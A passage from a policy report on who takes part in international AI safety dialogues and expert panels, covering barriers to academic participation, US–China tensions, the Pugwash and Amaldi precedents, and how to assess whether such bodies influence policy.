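Academics based in Africa, Latin America and India are also missing from the first four IDAIS statements and the Safety Report's 2026 writing team. The cause could be language, the cost of travel, a shortage of well-funded AI laboratories, or organisers' lack of contacts in these regions. Half of the UN panel's African members work at universities in Europe or North America, which suggests that many qualified researchers have moved to richer institutions, where organisers were more likely to meet them.

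### Invited but unwilling

Some academics may decline because they dislike talk of catastrophe. The best evidence comes from a survey by O'Donovan's team at University College London, who emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors in June and July 2024, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the questionnaire, but only about 5% of those invited finished it. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

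In the survey, 3,718 people wrote answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while only 3.4% named existential risk.

This is a mismatch with the first IDAIS statements, but the 3.4% figure makes it look larger than it is. The question asked for a single greatest worry, and a person who answers "misinformation" may still think extinction is worth discussing at a dialogue. Existential risk and the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and the loss of human agency add up to 12% at most. Malicious use, the most common worry, was also the main subject of the 2026 London declaration.

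Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, for asking respondents to put a probability on human extinction. Such a question prompts people to think about extinction, whereas an open question records only what comes to mind first. O'Donovan's team also has a position on the issue, since it wants policymakers to deal with present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

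Opinions about the future of AI partly explain the difference. About half of the respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. Scientists who worry mainly about hype have a reason to avoid meetings that might add to it, but the published results do not show whether anyone would refuse an invitation for this reason.

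If the respondents were typical, 3.4% of the 165,226 authors would be more than 5,000 researchers, many times the number of seats. The low response rate makes this estimate uncertain, but it would have to be at least ten times too high before there were too few worried scientists to fill the seats.

Conversations with academics are weaker evidence. They can suggest reasons to test in a survey, but they can't show how common each reason is. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argue that academic experts prefer technical questions to discussing existential risks "with an alarmist attitude". Sun belongs to the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and has met many of the people he writes about. Their list of resources includes a post about lessons from talking to more than 100 academics, published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.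 The link goes to a section on how people dislike alarmism. Informal conversations have no defined sample, the questions can vary, and the person asking also interprets the answers. Academics may also answer differently when they think someone is trying to persuade them.

Other academics may decide that the work isn't worth their time. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the Safety Report, observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the AI community gives less prestige to surveys of existing research than to new findings. The call for papers for NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, doesn't mention surveys, although the conference has published a few. Scientists who contribute to the Safety Report or the UN panel are asked to review existing research, so one who spends six months on it may have little to show a hiring committee.

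This is one well-placed participant's account, not a measurement, and some facts count against it. Doctoral students did much of the work on the Safety Report, and the IPCC finds authors without paying them. But those students may be a special case, because Bommasani, Kapoor, Longpre and Casper all publish on AI policy, so the Safety Report was close to their normal research. A specialist in computer vision would gain much less from working on it.

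Bommasani also thinks that a "sizable fraction" of the NeurIPS community is averse to policy and politics in general, and that hostility towards scientists among some American policymakers may make researchers warier of politicised subjects. Both points are his impressions. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. This gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers want nothing to do with the consequences of their work, although agreeing with a survey statement takes much less effort than giving up a week to act on it.

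### Willing but unable

Researchers have studied suspicion of contact with China more than any other barrier. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the campaign mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. It dropped the name "China Initiative" in early 2022.

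Scientists who meet Chinese colleagues may have to disclose the contact, and failing to do so can bring legal trouble. Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Among the 445 who wanted to avoid applying for federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

Other studies looked at different groups. Inside Higher Ed describes a survey that included scientists who were not Chinese, so their answers can be compared with those of Chinese scientists. Ambrose (2022) reports on a survey by the American Physical Society. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* includes interviews about investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on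 China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the most recent evidence, an experiment by Furnas, Jia, Roberts and Wang. Participants judged a research proposal that had already passed peer review, and only the foreign partner's country varied.

| Source | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities, 2021–22 | 72% did not feel safe as researchers; 65% worried about collaborating with China |
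| Inside Higher Ed | Scientists in the US without US citizenship | Investigations had affected plans to stay for 42.1% of Chinese and 7.1% of other scientists |
| Ambrose | 1,445 physicists and others working in the US | 9% had instructions to withdraw from international collaborations; 16% chose to withdraw |
| *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* | 12 scientists, mostly senior and in the life sciences | Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions |
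| Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions | 7,154 US-based scientists | 48% gave unconditional support to a project with a German partner, 30% to the same project with a Chinese one |

The survey by Xie and colleagues probably overstates the fear. They conducted it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to one of the prosecutions, and they had no list to draw a random sample from. They acknowledge that both likely biases would exaggerate the harm. The survey that Inside Higher Ed describes is helpful because it shows a large difference between Chinese and other foreign scientists, which can't be due to general worries about living abroad.

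The experiment has the best design because it randomly assigned which country each person read about. However, only about 3% of the scientists in the original sample took part, and they were judging someone else's project rather than deciding whether to join one themselves. Among 1,249 people from the American policy community, unconditional support was 68% for the German partner and 28% for the Chinese one. Track II participants hope to influence people like these, so a scientist who returns from Beijing with a good idea may find them suspicious of its origin.

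In Ambrose's figures, more people withdrew by choice than on instruction, which suggests that caution goes beyond what employers require. None of these findings concerns AI dialogues, and several predate IDAIS. The fear is well documented, but its effect on attendance is only inferred, though the inference is strong for American scientists of Chinese origin.

In 2025, the US House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its defence legislation. The bill would have cut off federal research funding from people who collaborated with "foreign adversaries". University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA conference bill is released* (2025) notes that "collaboration" included taking part in conferences and that the bill would have covered the previous five years. According to the American Institute of Physics, grant applicants would also have had to disclose any travel to China, Russia, Iran or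 North Korea. An American who went to the Beijing dialogue in 2024 could have lost funding over a trip that was legal at the time. Negotiators left the bill out of the final text that December, but scientists deciding whether to travel still have to consider that a similar proposal could succeed later.

Chinese scientists have reasons for caution too. The Quincy Institute, which favours more scientific exchange, reports that many now see dependence on American partners as a risk to their careers, and that some research groups voluntarily avoid such partners. Others have left the United States. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, counts 2,621 departures of scientists of Chinese descent in 2021, up from 900 in 2010. Two thirds of the 2021 group moved to China. The count relies on surnames and published affiliations, and departures were already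 rising before 2018. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, now heads an AI institute at Peking University. He could still attend a dialogue as an academic, but American universities have lost someone who knows both systems.

Fear of leaks affects a different group. IAPS warns that participants in unofficial talks might explain how to build stronger systems or reveal how capable their country's systems already are. They can reveal this by accident, for instance by mentioning which research areas a company is investing in. Discussing safety work can also help a rival build stronger systems. Training a model on human feedback, a common safety technique, makes it easier to control and therefore more useful, including to a rival's armed forces. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests for knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve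 information that governments keep secret.

Employers may therefore refuse to let people go. IAPS suggests that AI developers could be wary of sending staff, and Guest and colleagues expected the same of institutions more generally. Both are arguments from people who study or organise dialogues, and neither gives a count of refusals. The problem is probably worst for professors who also work for a company and for anyone with access to unreleased models. Most academics publish what they know, but they still face some paperwork, since national guidance may ask them to check foreign collaborators against sanctions lists and consult export-control rules. Small universities may lack the staff that large ones have to help with this.

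The evidence on travel money and visas is thin. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) describes an American Institute of Physics survey, which found that nearly a fifth of physical scientists had lost federal funding since early 2025 and that international travel had also suffered. AI researchers may have fared better or worse. Bommasani mentions visas as a routine obstacle to attending NeurIPS but gives no number. Money probably matters less for a small dialogue whose organisers want particular people than for an open conference where most participants pay their own way.

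The growth of AI companies reduces academic participation. Professors who take company jobs stop being academics, and the EU panel's rules exclude them. Those who stay at universities often lack the computing power and access to unreleased models needed to contribute new evidence. A majority of respondents told O'Donovan and colleagues that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. One wrote, "Leading edge of research is not in universities", and another complained that only rich organisations can afford the specialised chips.

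These survey answers record opinions, not how many academics left for companies or how many meetings they missed as a result. About 1% of answers concerned the state of AI research and even fewer concerned the cost of computing, so this was not a leading worry. Replacing academics with company researchers might change a discussion less than expected. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images. However, company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and they may be less willing to criticise their employer in front of officials than in a questionnaire.

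### Present once but not again

Most people who signed one of the first four IDAIS statements and had the chance to sign another of the four did so. Half of the 58 signatories signed only once, but that half includes 11 who first signed in Shanghai, the last of the four. Of the 47 who first signed earlier, 29 signed again and 18 did not.

Of the 30 writers who worked on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 17 did not write for the next one. Turnover was lower among the senior advisers. Writing takes much more time than advising, so unpaid or poorly credited work may have worn the writers out. Many of the writers were also doctoral students, who may have left because they graduated or changed jobs. Or the chair may have wanted different specialists for a narrower report.

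Location is another plausible reason. The Chinese share of IDAIS signatories rises when the group meets in China, so some people probably attend only when the meeting is nearby. Organisers also bring in newcomers on purpose. Interviews with people who left would help separate these explanations, but no organiser seems to have published any.

### Plenty of applicants, few seats

More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats, and hundreds applied to the EU, so a general shortage of willing experts seems unlikely. An older survey by Dafoe and his co-authors also suggests this. It found high levels of trust in international and scientific organisations among 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

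Applying for a UN seat is easier than doing the work, however, and not every applicant was an academic. A UN appointment also carries prestige and official approval that a closed meeting with Chinese scientists lacks, so an American professor might happily accept the appointment but worry about attending the meeting.

Joint research is better evidence of willingness to work together because it takes real effort. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. China stayed in the lead in later years, although they excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

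The Quincy Institute gives a more pessimistic account of science as a whole. Papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Joint work on "advanced neural network applications", one of its topic categories, dropped by 54% over a decade. Collaboration between the United States and the EU grew by 21% from 2017 to 2024, so Americans had not lost interest in foreign partners generally. The two accounts are compatible, since China can remain the largest partner in a small field while the total for AI declines. Published papers reflect decisions made years earlier, so they may understate the latest fall.

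Scientists in both countries still value collaboration. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), a survey by Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona, found that 76.1% of non-Chinese scientists and 85.8% of Chinese scientists considered collaboration with scientists in China important to their own research. But co-authors can work by email and don't have to be seen with a foreign official.

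This evidence suggests that most of the absence is due to how participants are selected, and that only certain groups are scarce. These probably include American scientists with Chinese ties, people with inside knowledge of unreleased models, and experts who still work in poorer countries. Sceptics of catastrophic risk are plentiful, so if a dialogue has none, its organisers either did not invite them or did not offer an agenda they would accept.

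### A larger role for NeurIPS

Bommasani would avoid much of the selection problem by going to NeurIPS, where many scientists already gather. The conference had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024 and over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025. He argues that good policy needs new evidence, reviews of that evidence, and a way for scientists to establish what they agree on. NeurIPS already publishes new evidence and the Safety Report reviews it, but when he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he found no organisation that helped scientists establish where they agree.

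In his view, the government summits are too political for this work, and the Safety Report's team is already busy enough. He proposes three trials for NeurIPS:

- A standing working group would meet during the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year at first, would publish surveys of scientists' views and studies of why results conflict.
- The main programme would include debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after the conference to measure agreement.

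The group would start with technical questions that policymakers can't answer alone. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some companies to test their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. They also disagree about using computing power to decide which models a law should cover. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger.

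Bommasani answers two objections that researchers might raise. The first is that policy is not the job of a scientific conference. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has grown steadily since the 1980s. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much, since some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 while others consider it a normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that opponents can often agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, they may dispute how dangerous an open-weight model is but agree to compare it with the tools people already have.

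That works well for technical questions but less well for the extreme risks that brought the IDAIS founders together, for a reason Bommasani himself gives. Critics of the IPCC have argued that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes with numbers attached and plays down extreme possibilities, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about those possibilities. A NeurIPS consensus could therefore be broad and useful while leaving out the subject that some of its supporters care about most.

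The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem, because AI companies provide much of its funding and their staff attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else. But the conference has no similar way to set aside its sponsors when it discusses which companies a law should cover.

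No government has asked NeurIPS for its advice, either. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. For Cash and colleagues, legitimacy also depends on whether the people who use the advice think the process treated them fairly. This is partly why the IPCC involves governments from the start. NeurIPS would gain many more participants than the UN panel, but officials would have less reason to listen to them.

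The trials would widen participation to different degrees. A working group of community leaders and policy specialists would probably include many people who already sit on other bodies. If NeurIPS ran the surveys online, they could reach thousands of people who don't sit on any, including those who can't get a visa. The surveys would need a much higher response rate than the London questionnaire's 5% or so.

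### What organisers have tried

Open calls have the clearest results. The UN's call led to a panel from many more regions than IDAIS has reached, though this was partly because the UN also balanced its choices by region. Networks still matter under an open call, as the Cambridge group on the EU panel shows. People have to hear about a call and think they have a chance, and selectors may still favour names they recognise.

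There is much less evidence on how pay affects participation. The EU panel pays for some tasks but is too new to show whether fees help. The IPCC's experience suggests that a body can fill its seats without fees, but it doesn't show who declined because their university would not cover the time. This could be a particular problem in countries where academics need a second income.

Fellowships can give younger researchers time. Bommasani held one at Stanford when he wrote his proposal. The MATS projects with the Safe AI Forum give junior people experience in researching international agreements, though not a place at a dialogue. For established professors, relief from teaching would probably help more than a small fee, but only their universities can grant it, and none of the six initiatives is known to have arranged it.

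Organisers can reduce the fear of leaks by choosing topics carefully. IAPS recommends subjects such as lessons from outside audits, national regulation and detecting abnormal behaviour in AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared safety protocols and ways to verify what others claim about their AI. This advice is practical, as the Venice dialogue and the Singapore conference both took up verification. However, participants may have to avoid discussing some of the most effective safety techniques, because those also make AI systems more useful.

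Keeping attendance confidential protects people who fear suspicion at home, but it means participants get even less career credit for taking part, which especially affects young scientists. Letting each participant decide whether to be named would help, though colleagues at home might then wonder about the missing names.

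## Whether single meetings or standing bodies build relationships and change policy

The AI dialogues are only a few years old, so it is too early to know what decades of meetings might achieve. The best-documented precedent is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries began to discuss nuclear weapons in 1957. Noema's article on the Venice dialogue presents IDAIS as a similar exchange for AI and credits Pugwash with a part in five arms-control agreements. British Pugwash (2025), a national branch of the organisation, lists the same five, but historians are more cautious about its influence.

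### The Pugwash conferences

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and one of the crew died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto that urged scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the conference.

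Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how this meeting became a series. The participants set up a Continuing Committee of five, which met two or three times a year and chose the topics, venues and guests for later conferences. The conferences usually lasted three to five days. People spoke in private and as individuals, and the organisers published a statement afterwards. Attendance grew quickly, reaching 175 in 1962, and from 1964 smaller study groups examined single subjects in depth. By 1967 there were 22 national groups, which followed nuclear developments at home and reported to the Continuing Committee.

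The first agreement usually credited to Pugwash is the test-ban treaty of 1963. Negotiators had been stuck on underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared they would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of automatic recording stations, soon known as "black boxes", which would leave very few events for inspectors to check. Two months later, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) *Newsletter* (1962) reported repeated signs of official Soviet interest. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made the boxes one of his main proposals, according to a later FAS newsletter.

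An idea from an unofficial meeting reached a head of government within about half a year. Its effect on the treaty is much less clear. American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned ones, so the Pugwash scientists' boxes built on an existing idea. The boxes also did not settle the argument over inspections. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* shows that in February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three, about what it had offered in 1960. The treaty that followed banned every kind of nuclear test except underground ones, so it did not need the boxes.

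The negotiators also faced other pressures. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Washington was concerned about world opinion, American allies and the spread of nuclear weapons. Pietrobon (2016) describes a different unofficial channel, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who visited Khrushchev twice as President Kennedy's emissary, in 1962 and 1963. Pietrobon considers Cousins's part small but well timed.

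The case that Pugwash changed policy is stronger for missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous for two reasons. A country could overwhelm its rival's defences by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened retaliation.

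Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* traces how this argument may have reached Soviet leaders, relying mainly on research by political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. The conferences had made these smaller meetings possible, since in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. Some Soviet participants also had connections to the top leadership.

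The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced the decision. Rani found very little evidence that they appealed directly to the leaders, and thought two explanations about equally likely. The leaders may still have hoped that missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial. Or their technical advisers had already given up on it, and limiting it was a way to reach an agreement with Washington while conceding little. Rani nevertheless treats the treaty as a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, which is generous given that the second explanation is about as likely as the first.

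### The case against Pugwash

The Soviet members were not independent, since Moscow tried to direct their delegation and use it for propaganda. Rani notes that this control had weakened by the time missile defence came up. In the United States, critics called Pugwash a Communist front. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Americans had official ties too. Some kept in close contact with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one official advisory board from meeting Soviet scientists bilaterally through Pugwash.

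These ties contradicted the principle that scientists came as individuals, but they were also how ideas reached governments. A Soviet physicist without connections could have spoken more freely but would have had far less chance of changing policy. Chinese participants in IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who are close to their government are probably also less free to speak, but far more likely to change policy, than participants without such ties.

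The other main objection is that much of the praise comes from people with a reason to give it. One of Evangelista's best sources in the Moscow archives is a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet group, who was trying to justify continued government support. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, found more independent support in a review that his foundation had helped to fund. The review cites people closely involved in both sets of negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. It also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Rotblat had helped to found the conferences, so Gorbachev may have said this partly out of politeness.

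Scholars disagree about how much influence networks of scientists such as Pugwash have had. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argued that such networks were important, while many observers considered their influence negligible. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion around policy and may also have influenced policy directly. In a book about Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call the organisation's impact on world politics "modest".

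### The Amaldi conferences

A smaller series of meetings tried to involve national academies of science as institutions. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on arms control, known as CISAC. Between June 1981 and April 1986 it held eight private meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two groups published no statements, but the Americans kept their government fully informed.

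CISAC then looked for a European partner. It invited 11 European scientists to Washington in June 1986, among them the physicist Klaus Gottstein. According to Gottstein's *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (2011), the European institutions were reluctant. Germany's Max Planck Society had no mandate to advise the government, and the Royal Society in London and the French academy gave similarly evasive answers. Only the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome set up a group of its own, at the initiative of the physicist Edoardo Amaldi. It hosted the first conference in June 1988, where participants discussed, among other subjects, how nuclear reactors could burn material from unwanted warheads. The Royal Society and the French and American academies did not take part as institutions, though some of their members came privately.

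The Amaldi conferences ran for more than twenty years without producing the standing European committee that CISAC had wanted. There were eight in the first eight years and ten in the next fifteen. In 2010 Gottstein was still asking whether Europe could create a counterpart to CISAC, and whether the conferences still served their original purpose. An established institution may enter a political subject more slowly than its own members do, because it has a mandate and a reputation to protect.

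### How many participants meet again

A meeting of 30 people contains 435 possible pairs. The number of people who return for a second meeting determines how many of those pairs can build on an earlier conversation.

| Participants who return | Pairs who meet again | New pairs | Different people at the two meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 420 | 54 |
| 20 | 190 | 245 | 40 |

If 20 people return instead of six, more than 12 times as many pairs meet again, but the meetings reach 14 fewer people and bring together 175 fewer new pairs. Organisers who want to know what Chinese experts think should probably choose the option that reaches more people. The head of the Soviet delegation took several meetings to persuade, which suggests that changing a sceptic's mind requires inviting the same people back.

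A rising share of IDAIS signatories had signed before, so more pairs could have signed an earlier statement together. Of the 25 people who signed the Beijing statement, 12 had signed at Ditchley, so 66 of the 300 possible pairs (22%) had both signed before. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories were returning, so at most 210 of the 496 pairs (42%) had signed together before. The true number is lower because some of the 21 had signed different earlier statements. At the second Singapore conference, only about 30% of the people named were returning, so fewer than one pair in ten could have met at the first conference.

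The International AI Safety Report combines the two patterns. Of its 33 writers in 2026, 13 had written for the previous edition, so in 15% of the possible pairs of writers, both had worked on it. Of the 24 senior advisers, 23 had served before, so the share of pairs was 92%. But writers spend months on a shared text, while two advisers may send in comments without ever speaking to each other. These figures therefore show how many people had the chance to get to know each other, not whether they came to trust each other. Showing trust would take evidence like Rani's, in which people who knew a participant reported that he had changed his mind and explained why. None of the AI dialogues seems to have produced such an account.

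Organisers can set different rates of turnover for different meetings, as Pugwash did. The 175 people at its 1962 London conference formed 15,225 possible pairs, most of which are unlikely to have talked. The large conferences introduced people, while the Continuing Committee and the study groups brought a few of them together more often. An AI dialogue could do the same by inviting many newcomers to its main meeting and asking a small, stable group from each country to meet between main meetings.

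### People who link the bodies

At least seven people have had roles in two or more of the six initiatives, and a name-by-name comparison of all the membership lists would probably find others. Yoshua Bengio has had a role in all of them except the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The other three founders of IDAIS also had roles in the Singapore initiative. Adam Gleave has had roles in IDAIS and the EU panel, and Fu Ying in IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Safety Report and the EU code of practice.

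The overlap saves time because a new body can start from definitions and drafts that some of its members already know. People who have watched one process fail can also warn those running the next one. The UN panel, for example, had a co-chair who had already led an international assessment.

Bengio had a leading part in the Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel. If all three give the same warning, a minister may wrongly think that three groups reached it separately. The warning may still be right, but agreement among three groups with no members in common would be better evidence for it.

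Overlap can also narrow the range of views. In the 1960s the American and Soviet members of Pugwash based their discussions on nuclear deterrence, while the Japanese members wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. John Krige, a reviewer in the forum with Evangelista and colleagues, praises a historian for drawing attention to this dissent. The two countries with the most nuclear weapons had the most influence on which questions seemed realistic. If the same AI scientists plan several agendas, researchers who care more about discrimination or jobs may find those subjects missing each time.

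Depending on a few people can hurt a group's reputation, too. Pugwash broke with Eaton as it entered its third year because the American public had come to see him as pro-Soviet. Chatham House warns that policymakers may co-opt "independent" experts, reframe what they say or blame them. An attack on a scientist who sits on several AI bodies could now damage all of them. Pugwash reduced this risk by rotating every seat on its committee except that of Rotblat, the secretary general. In 1962 it also cut the share of seats held by Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to make room for other regions.

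### How to test a claim of influence

Kraft and colleagues mention two kinds of influence, on a particular policy and on the general climate of opinion. Claims about opinion are very hard to test. A claim about a particular policy is easier, and needs four kinds of evidence:

1. **A dated idea.** A document shows that the group had the idea before the government acted.
2. **A route.** Someone passed it to a person who could make or shape the decision.
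3. **Adoption.** The decision contains the idea in a recognisable form.
4. **A check on rival explanations.** The government would probably not have done the same thing anyway.

The black box case passes the first two tests. Khrushchev took up the proposal, but the treaty did not include the boxes. The missile defence case passes the first test and has a plausible route to policy, and the idea was adopted in the treaty, but rival explanations remain strong.

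A policy is easier to trace to a particular dialogue when the idea behind it is unusual. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for treaties on advanced AI and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of computing power. The suggested limits ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the EU had already put such a threshold into law. If a future treaty included one, an earlier request from a dialogue's participants would not be enough to show that the dialogue was responsible.

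Little research has examined whether Track II diplomacy works. Rani cites a review by Stephen Clare that found one statistical study with a positive result, which Clare gave little weight. The effect of unofficial talks is hard to measure mainly because the conditions that make them possible may also improve official relations. If two governments become friendlier, they may sign a treaty and let their scientists meet, even if the scientists contributed nothing to the treaty.

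Rani examined a single case, Pugwash, in detail. A commenter writing a doctorate on arms control objected that choosing a famous success could bias the result. Rani replied that the aim was to see how large the benefits can be, since a few successes may account for most of the value of such talks. That is a sensible reason to study Pugwash, but the study doesn't show how many dialogues achieve nothing, which a funder would also need to know.

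The table applies the four tests to the most prominent claim for each AI initiative. "Good" means the recipient has acknowledged or cited the contribution. "Fair" means the claim passes the first three tests but a strong rival explanation remains.

| Initiative | Claim | Idea on record | Route | Adoption | Main rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Its "red lines" changed government policy | March 2024 | Meetings with officials | By campaigners, but not by governments | Safety advocates would have campaigned anyway | Weak |
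| Brookings–Tsinghua | It led to the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons | April 2024 | Reports to both governments | November 2024 | Official talks and proposals in the press | Fair |
| Summits and Singapore | The Singapore priorities directed research funding | April 2025 | Officials and funders who took part | No dedicated fund known | Funders have their own priorities | Weak |
| AI Safety Report | It shaped the UN panel's account of the evidence | By February 2026 | Citation and a shared leader | July 2026 | Bengio might have raised it anyway | Good for experts, weak for laws |
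| UN panel | It changed a government's decision | July 2026 | Presentation to governments | None known | – | Too early |
| EU panel | It shaped the questions to AI companies | By November 2026 | Direct advice to the AI Office | November 2026 | Staff might have asked the same questions | Good |

The standing bodies get higher grades, but having permanent members may not be the reason. The EU panel advises a single office with legal powers, which makes its advice harder to ignore and easier to trace. The grades measure evidence of influence, so they may understate the influence of confidential dialogues such as Brookings–Tsinghua.

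### Quick meetings and lasting bodies

The argument for single meetings is that they are quicker to arrange and leave people freer to speak. Singapore held its first conference about ten weeks after the Paris summit showed how divided governments were. The UN took 17 months to appoint the members of its scientific panel after deciding to create it, and the EU took 22 months to appoint its own after the AI Act entered into force. Participants in an unofficial meeting can also demand a ban or a treaty, which the UN panel and the Safety Report are not allowed to do. Cousins is an extreme example, since he needed the trust of two leaders at the right moment but no committee or mandate.

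Single meetings can be slower than they look, though. Two years passed between the Russell–Einstein manifesto and the first Pugwash conference, partly because the organisers struggled to find money and to appear politically neutral. The Singapore conference agreed on a text so soon because its committee could draw on earlier work, including the Safety Report, which is a standing project.

The argument for standing bodies is that political leaders may not be ready to act on an idea when scientists first agree on it. In Rani's account, Soviet scientists became more receptive to limits on missile defence in 1964, their leaders took an interest in the debate in 1967, and the treaty came in 1972. Rani concludes that outsiders have the best chance when leaders already have other reasons to want a policy. A group that has dispersed by then can't use the opportunity. More recently, the Safety Report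 continued after the loss of interest in Paris and the American withdrawal.

Dialogues can last without an official mandate, as Pugwash and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have. But Pugwash needed money and was almost constantly in danger of insolvency. Karnofsky reports that its American group wanted $50,000 for 1963 but usually had about half of what it needed. Even the UN panel, which has an official mandate, has needed outside donors.

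Single meetings and standing bodies are both harder to use for AI than for nuclear weapons. In the Soviet Union, the people whom scientists hoped to persuade controlled the missiles. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, notes on Brookings' podcast that no state has a monopoly on AI, which companies developed with a lot of help from universities. A scientist who persuades a minister may therefore have to wait for a law, and then for companies to comply. The missile treaty also came eight years after the first change of mind, which would be far too slow if dangerous cyberattack capabilities spread within one year, as the London declaration predicted.

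A standing body can respond sooner by calling extra meetings when something happens, as the EU panel did in October 2026. The panel could meet at short notice because the Commission had already chosen its members and checked them for conflicts of interest.
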